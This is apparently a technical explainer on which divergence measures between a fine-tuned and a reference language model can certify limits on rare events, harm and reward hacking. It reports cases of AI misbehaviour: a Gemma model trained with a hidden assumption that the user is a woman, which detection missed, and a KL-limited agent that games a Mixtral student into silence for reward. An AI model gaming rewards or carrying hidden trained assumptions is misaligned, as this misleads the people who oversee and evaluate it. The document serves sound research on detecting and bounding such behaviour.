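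The method failed to detect that a Gemma model had been trained to assume the user is a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 original prompts seemed likely to reveal this assumption, and even on those the trained model showed it no more often than the base model. The assumption did appear with prompts such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", so a separate group of similar questions might have exposed it.

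## What each measure can and cannot certify

To certify something is to prove a bound at a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. Often the bound that matters is on the probability of an event, such as a response containing working malware. Let q be the probability of the event under the reference policy and p its probability under the new policy. If q is one in a million and the divergence between the policies is D, how large can p be?

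### Bounds on the probability of an event

An event has probability p under one policy and q under the other, and D is the KL or Rényi divergence between the policies' output distributions. Grouping outputs by whether they contain the event can't raise either divergence, so the divergence between (p, 1 − p) and (q, 1 − q) is at most D. For a given q and D, the resulting limit on p depends on the measure.

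With the max-divergence, no density ratio exceeds e^D, so

p ≤ e^D × q

With a Rényi divergence of order α above 1, the two-bin inequality is

p^α q^(1−α) + (1 − p)^α (1 − q)^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)D)

The second term is never negative, so the inequality still holds without it. Solving for p gives

p ≤ (q × e^D)^((α−1)/α)

With KL, the inequality is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ D

The terms p ln p and (1 − p) ln(1 − p) add up to at least −ln 2, and (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − q)) is never negative. What remains is p ln(1/q) − ln 2 ≤ D, so

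p ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/q)

These short formulas are slightly loose because they drop terms. A computer can solve the two-bin inequalities exactly, and at order 2 the exact solution is p ≤ q + √(χ² q(1 − q)), where χ² = e^D − 1. For a divergence of 1 nat and an event with a reference probability of one in a million, the limits on p are:

| Measure with a value of 1 nat | Short formula | Exact solution |
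|---|---|---|
| Max-divergence | 0.00027% | 0.00027% |
| Rényi, α = 2 | 0.16% | 0.13% |
| KL(new ‖ reference) | 12% | 9.5% |
| KL(reference ‖ new) | none | 63% |

The last row shows why the direction of the divergence D matters. When the outputs are sampled from the reference, a new behaviour adds almost nothing to D except by taking probability away from the old ones. The new behaviour's probability can be at most about 1 − e^(−D), even if the reference never produces it.

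### What the bounds give for policies A and B

The next table applies the exact solutions to the two example policies. Its entries are responses per million, with prompts drawn at random. The last row gives the highest probability that any event of the stated rarity actually has under each policy.

| Limit from | A, event with q = 1 per million | B, same q | A, event with q = 1 per billion | B, same q |
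|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean KL | 1,000 | 1,000 | 488 | 488 |
| Rényi, α = 2 | 106 | 708 | 3.3 | 22 |
| Rényi, α = 3 | 32 | 694 | 0.32 | 6.9 |
| Max-divergence | 1.12 | 1,000 | 0.0011 | 1.0 |
| Actual highest | 1.12 | 632 | 0.0011 | 1.0 |

When an event's probability under the reference, q, is one per million, the mean KL of 0.0059 nats allows a probability of about 1,000 per million. B reaches 600 per million when the event is "a special prompt, answered with an output from the reference's top 0.1%". The KL limit is therefore nearly right for B, but about 900 times too high for A. The short formula would give 5%, which is useless for either. The KL limit also falls very slowly as events get rarer. If the event is a thousand times less likely under the reference, the KL limit is still 488 per million, whereas the max-divergence limit falls a thousandfold.

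KL is therefore a poor tool for certifying that rare events stay rare. Proving that an event's probability rises from one in a million to no more than ten in a million would require a mean KL below 0.000014 nats, but the noise floor in the earlier example of two mismatched programs was 0.2 nats.

The table assumes that the divergences are known. As earlier sections explained, samples can't provide an upper bound on any of them unless the developer knows a cap on the density ratios. Coverage avoids this problem. Outputs with a ratio below N can contribute at most N × q to the event's probability, and all other outputs together have a probability of Cov_N, so

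p ≤ N × q + Cov_N

Suppose we sample 2,995 random prompts, draw one response to each from the new policy, and find no density ratio of 10 or more. Then Cov₁₀ is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. With the same confidence, any event that has probability q under the reference policy has probability at most 10q + 0.1% under the new policy.

A developer who can recognize the event could also test for it directly. If 2,995 responses from the new policy contain no malware, the policy's malware rate is at most 0.1% with the same confidence, and no reference policy is needed. The coverage bound has the advantage of applying to every event at once, including those nobody thought to test for, but it requires q, the event's probability under the reference policy. Showing that q is below one in a million takes about three million reference responses without the event, which is realistic mainly for a reference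 with a long record of use.

### Excluded prompts and chosen prompts

A divergence quantile limits the policy's behavior only on the prompts it covers. Suppose the 99% quantile of per-prompt KL is 0.1 nats, and the reference produces some event once in a million times on every prompt. On the covered prompts, the event's probability is at most 1.2%. On the other 1% of prompts, the policy could produce the event every time, so the overall limit is about 2.2%. For rarer events, the limit on covered prompts shrinks, but the other prompts still add 1%. B's 99.9% quantile is zero, so its limit for a random prompt is just over 0.1%, and B reaches 0.06%.

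All of this assumes that prompts arrive at random. Someone who has found one of B's special prompts can send it every time, and no quantile limits what happens then. The tail mean covers moderate changes in how often each prompt is sent. B's worst-1% tail mean of 0.59 nats limits the event's probability to 5.9% as long as no prompt becomes more than 100 times as common. An attacker who sends only special prompts makes them 1,000 times as common, so that limit doesn't apply.

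When an attacker can choose the prompt, only a bound over every prompt they could send covers the risk, and a sample maximum isn't such a bound. Even a proven maximum leaves some risk. If no prompt has a KL above 0.01 nats, an event with a one-in-a-million probability under one policy can still have a 0.16% probability under the other on a chosen prompt, or 1.6 expected successes in 1,000 attempts.

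### From events to expected harm: quantilizers

Events differ in severity, so a developer may prefer to limit expected harm. If harm is never negative, the max-divergence does this in one line:

expected harm under new policy = E[ρ × harm] ≤ e^D × expected harm under reference

where the average E is over the reference's outputs. For policy A, expected harm can rise by at most 11.7%. For policy B it can rise up to a thousandfold, which would happen if all of the reference's harm came from the very best-scoring outputs on special prompts.

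Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent called the quantilizer around this bound. It ranks the reference's actions by expected score and picks at random from a top share of them. If that share is 10%, each action in it becomes ten times as likely as under the reference and the rest are never chosen, so the expected cost is at most ten times the reference's, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains.

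*When to use quantilization* restates two optimality results in terms of the largest density ratio, t. If we know only the reference policy's expected harm, all of that harm could come from the action with the highest ratio, so no policy whose largest ratio is t can guarantee expected harm below t times the reference's. Among policies whose ratios never exceed t, the quantilizer gets the highest expected score, because it gives the highest-scoring actions t times their reference probability until the total reaches 1. For example, best-of-1,000 and a quantilizer that uses the top 0.1% both have a largest ratio of 1,000, but the average score quantile is 99.90% for best-of-1,000 and 99.95% for the quantilizer.

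The guarantee depends on harm never being negative. Suppose one reference action in a thousand has a hidden benefit of 1,000, another one in a thousand has a hidden harm of 1,000, and the rest have neither. The reference's expected hidden value is zero. A quantilizer that uses the top 0.1% might always choose the harmful action, and its expected hidden value would then be −1,000, not a thousand times zero. *When to use quantilization* concludes that only exact imitation of the reference has any guarantee if hidden effects have no limit in either direction. If losses have a known limit, even a pure maximizer can't lose more than that.

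A penalty on improbable actions doesn't offer the same protection. An agent that maximizes the score plus a multiple of the action's log-probability under the reference policy usually puts all its probability on one action, so that action's density ratio is one divided by its reference probability.

Ratios also multiply over repeated decisions. With twenty independent choices at a ratio of ten, the ratio for the whole sequence can reach 10²⁰, and ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI's summary. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions with a polynomial-time algorithm, but only under the assumption that costs are independent.

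### Average scores with light tails and heavy tails

KL can also limit the change in an average score if the score has light tails under the reference. Mroueh assumes that the reference's scores are sub-Gaussian, which means that their exponential averages are no larger than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any λ above zero, a standard inequality gives

λ × change in average score ≤ KL + ln E[exp(λ × (score − mean))] ≤ KL + λ²σ²/2

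Dividing by λ and choosing the best value, λ = √(2 × KL)/σ, gives

change in average score ≤ σ × √(2 × KL)

At a mean KL of 0.0059 nats, the limit on the gain is 0.109σ. If scores are normally distributed, policy A gains about 0.10σ, close to the limit, and policy B gains 0.003σ. Mroueh uses the formula to explain why rewards in earlier experiments grew roughly with the square root of KL. If the tails are slightly heavier (sub-gamma), the limit has an additional term proportional to KL.

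The same limit applies to losses in quality, which is more useful for certification. If true quality is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under the reference policy, its average can't fall by more than σ√(2 × KL), whatever score the training used.

The sub-Gaussian formula fails when scores have heavy tails. Suppose the reference's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for t above 1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.87. Suppose also that a new policy scores above one million with probability 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 10¹⁸ for the reference. The KL is 0.0003 nats, but the average score rises by 15, or about 17 standard deviations. The formula would have limited the rise to 0.024 standard deviations. This is a case of the theorem by Kwa and colleagues described in the first section.

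It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. Kwa and colleagues note that such policies are one family among many high-scoring ones, and that training with a fixed KL penalty may well produce others. They prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the error in the reward is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. But they think independence probably fails in practice, and the result doesn't hold under the obvious weaker assumptions. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of quality but is large only at ordinary levels. Selecting for a high measured score then mostly selects for large errors, and true quality levels off at about one standard deviation above average.

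A bounded reward prevents this kind of failure but can remove the incentive to consider extreme outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that has no reason to consider huge gains and losses if its reward is clipped. Clipping the reward also doesn't limit the harm, so a developer worried about catastrophes can't assume that light-tailed rewards imply light-tailed damage.

### Chi-squared penalties

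KL is still the most common penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback as of 2026, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Several research groups have argued for replacing it with the chi-squared divergence, which is the order-2 Rényi divergence on another scale. In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence is about 10⁸, so a modest limit on it would have ruled out the policy.

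Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting to an imperfect reward when training uses a fixed set of preference data. Their method adds a chi-squared penalty by changing one line of Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse responses. With this penalty, they prove that the amount of data needed depends on how well the data cover a single good policy.

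*Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a measurable property, the correlation r between the reward used in training (the proxy) and the true reward on the reference's behaviour. The reason a guarantee is possible is easiest to see for single responses. Put both rewards in units of their standard deviations under the reference. The proxy is then r × true reward + √(1 − r²) × error, where the error has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. By the earlier chi-squared bound on average scores, the new policy can shift the average error by at most √χ², so

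true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

With a normally distributed proxy and r = 0.8, best-of-5 has a guaranteed true gain of 0.45 standard deviations. The guarantee falls to 0.05 at n = 20, and there is none from n = 22 onward. True quality may still be rising at that point, but this proof cannot show it.

*Correlated Proxies* applies its penalty to how often a policy reaches each combination of state and action, not only to its choices in each state. This change improved the true reward in all the benchmark environments, which were built to elicit reward hacking. Chi-squared divergence often did better than KL divergence and was less sensitive to the penalty's strength. To use the guarantee, a developer needs the true reward for a sample of reference outputs. If that sample misses a rare disaster, the estimated correlation between the proxy and true rewards will be too high. *Robust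 Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) study the drawbacks of caution in best-of-n and related methods. If the proxy's root-mean-square error under the reference is ε, its average error under the new policy is at most ε × √(1 + χ²). With scores between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.11 for best-of-10 but 1.12 for best-of-1,000, which exceeds the range of scores.

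The chi-squared penalty avoids such policies by favouring high scores less strongly. Suppose two responses score 1.0 and 0.5, and the penalty strength is 0.1. A KL penalty multiplies the reference policy's odds of the better response over the worse one by e⁵, or about 148, while the chi-squared penalty only doubles them. The smaller increase is safer if the scores are unreliable, but it makes too little use of them if they are accurate. Hsu and colleagues therefore choose between the two rules for each prompt, based on the tail of its scores, and report better results than with either rule alone. By "heavy tail" they mean that many responses score near a fixed maximum, which differs from the condition in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

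Some recent methods combine KL and chi-squared penalties. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) describes a mixture of the two as a stronger safeguard against over-optimization than KL alone. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses their sum, but defines chi-squared with an extra factor of ½ and claims that this halved value is never below KL. In the yes/no example, the halved value is 0.281 and KL is 0.316, so the claim holds only without the ½. Published chi-squared values are directly comparable only if they use the same definition.

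### When the reference is the problem

Every bound so far is relative to the reference policy's behaviour. If the reference gives dangerous medical advice on 5% of prompts, a policy with zero divergence from it does the same.

A small KL divergence from a reference model doesn't certify a small divergence from the trusted policy that the model imitates, even if the imitation is close. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that this is because KL has no triangle inequality. Suppose trusted humans never take a certain action, and a model trained to imitate them comes within 0.01 nats, measured as KL(humans ‖ model). The model may still take that action 1% of the time. A new policy that always takes it would then be 4.6 nats from the model but infinitely far from the humans.

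Their main theorem suggests that more training data may not solve this. It concerns an idealized imitator that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the human data and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program behaves like the humans until some unprecedented event occurs, then maximizes reward. If that program is 100 bits longer than an accurate description of the humans, no data from before the event can lower its weight relative to the accurate description, so the imitator keeps giving it at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times that description's weight. An agent can therefore adopt the program's behaviour while diverging from the imitator by only about 100 × ln 2 = 69 nats in total, however long it runs. More data helps only by reducing the supply of simple events that have not happened yet, which it does extremely slowly.

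Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher talking to a student played by Mixtral, and got a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. A hard limit kept the agent within 10 or 20 nats of Mixtral over a 256-token episode. The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. They used most of the allowed divergence early, and once both sides were silent, staying silent added almost none. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the original model's teaching better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents.

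Cohen and colleagues argue that such a teacher can't appear in even one in 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations in the human text Mixtral was trained on, so the agent is probably further from the humans than from Mixtral. That seems plausible, but nobody measured it. They call the 10-nat limit fairly tight, but best-of-n sampling reaches 10 nats only when n is about 60,000, so the experiment doesn't show that a limit of 0.1 nats would fail. It does show why total KL matters more than KL per token, because longer episodes with the same total KL budget had at least as large a share of empty replies.

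Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse, according to Cohen and colleagues, because it lets the agent move all the probability the limit allows onto reward-maximizing actions, even ones that the reference never takes. They propose changing the reference to a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the humans gives it. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, the imitator's probability for an action is never above the true one, so a KL limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the humans. The imitator's probabilities sum to less than 1, and the agent uses the remaining probability to ask for help. The proposal is still theoretical because nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently.

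### A high divergence isn't evidence of maximization

Suppose a fine-tuned model always declines a certain request with a sentence that the reference uses once in 10,000 responses. The per-prompt KL is 9.2 nats, well above the 5.91 nats of best-of-1,000, but the model may only have learned a new refusal style. We can't tell from the KL alone whether a policy is selecting outputs that serve some goal.

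Ranking outputs can test whether the new policy selects for a particular score. The developer chooses a score, draws 99 responses to each prompt from the reference policy, and finds where the new policy's response ranks among them. If the new policy does not select for that score, all 100 positions are equally likely. A policy that returns the highest-scoring of 1,000 reference responses would rank first about 91% of the time. The new refusal sentence could rank anywhere if its wording is unrelated to the score.

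The chain rule makes this precise:

KL = KL between the score distributions + average KL among outputs with equal scores

For best-of-n and the policies in Kwa and colleagues' proof, the second term is zero, so the policy changes only by favouring some scores over others. For the refusal sentence, the first term is zero and the second is 9.2 nats. A large first term is evidence of selection for that score or something correlated with it, such as length, but a small one doesn't rule out selection for an untested score.

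A high divergence does not show that a policy has become worse. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained policies on two kinds of reward model. Removing the KL penalty led to high divergence and poor performance with an ordinary reward model, but with one trained to give cautious scores, the policy trained without the penalty did better than the one trained with it.

### The measures compared

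In the table, "random prompts" means independent draws from the population that the claim is about.

| Measure | Main assumption | Data needed | What a low value proves | What a high value proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean KL | random prompts, and a cap on KL for an upper bound | log-probabilities from both policies, one response per prompt | bounded or light-tailed scores change little on average | the policies differ, but not where or how |
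| Maximum KL over all prompts | a proof, or a set small enough to measure in full | every prompt in the set | KL limits hold even for chosen prompts | at least one prompt has a large change |
| Sample maximum | random prompts, for a claim about other prompts | 2,995 prompts to cover 99.9% | a high quantile is low | a large change on a known prompt, once remeasured |
| Divergence quantile | random prompts | 299 prompts for 99%, 2,995 for 99.9% | KL limits hold outside the excluded share | a change on more than the excluded share |
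| Tail mean | random prompts and a cap on KL | several times as many prompts as the tail contains on average | mean KL stays low under moderate changes in use | the worst share changed a lot on average |
| Rényi, α = 2, or chi-squared | a cap on density ratios | many responses with both log-probabilities | rare events stay fairly rare, and finite-variance scores change little | some outputs became far more likely |
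| Max-divergence | a proof, or full probabilities for one token | usually not possible to estimate from samples | every event, and all non-negative harm, rises by at most a factor of e^D | one output has a high ratio, though it may never appear |
| Coverage at ratio N | random prompts | one response per prompt with both log-probabilities | any event has a probability of at most Nq + Cov_N | that share of responses became at least N times as likely |
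| Divergence profile | groups fixed in advance | a separate sample for each group | the chosen summary is low in every group | which group changed |
| Score ranking | a relevant score | about 99 reference responses per prompt | little selection for that score | selection for that score or a correlate |
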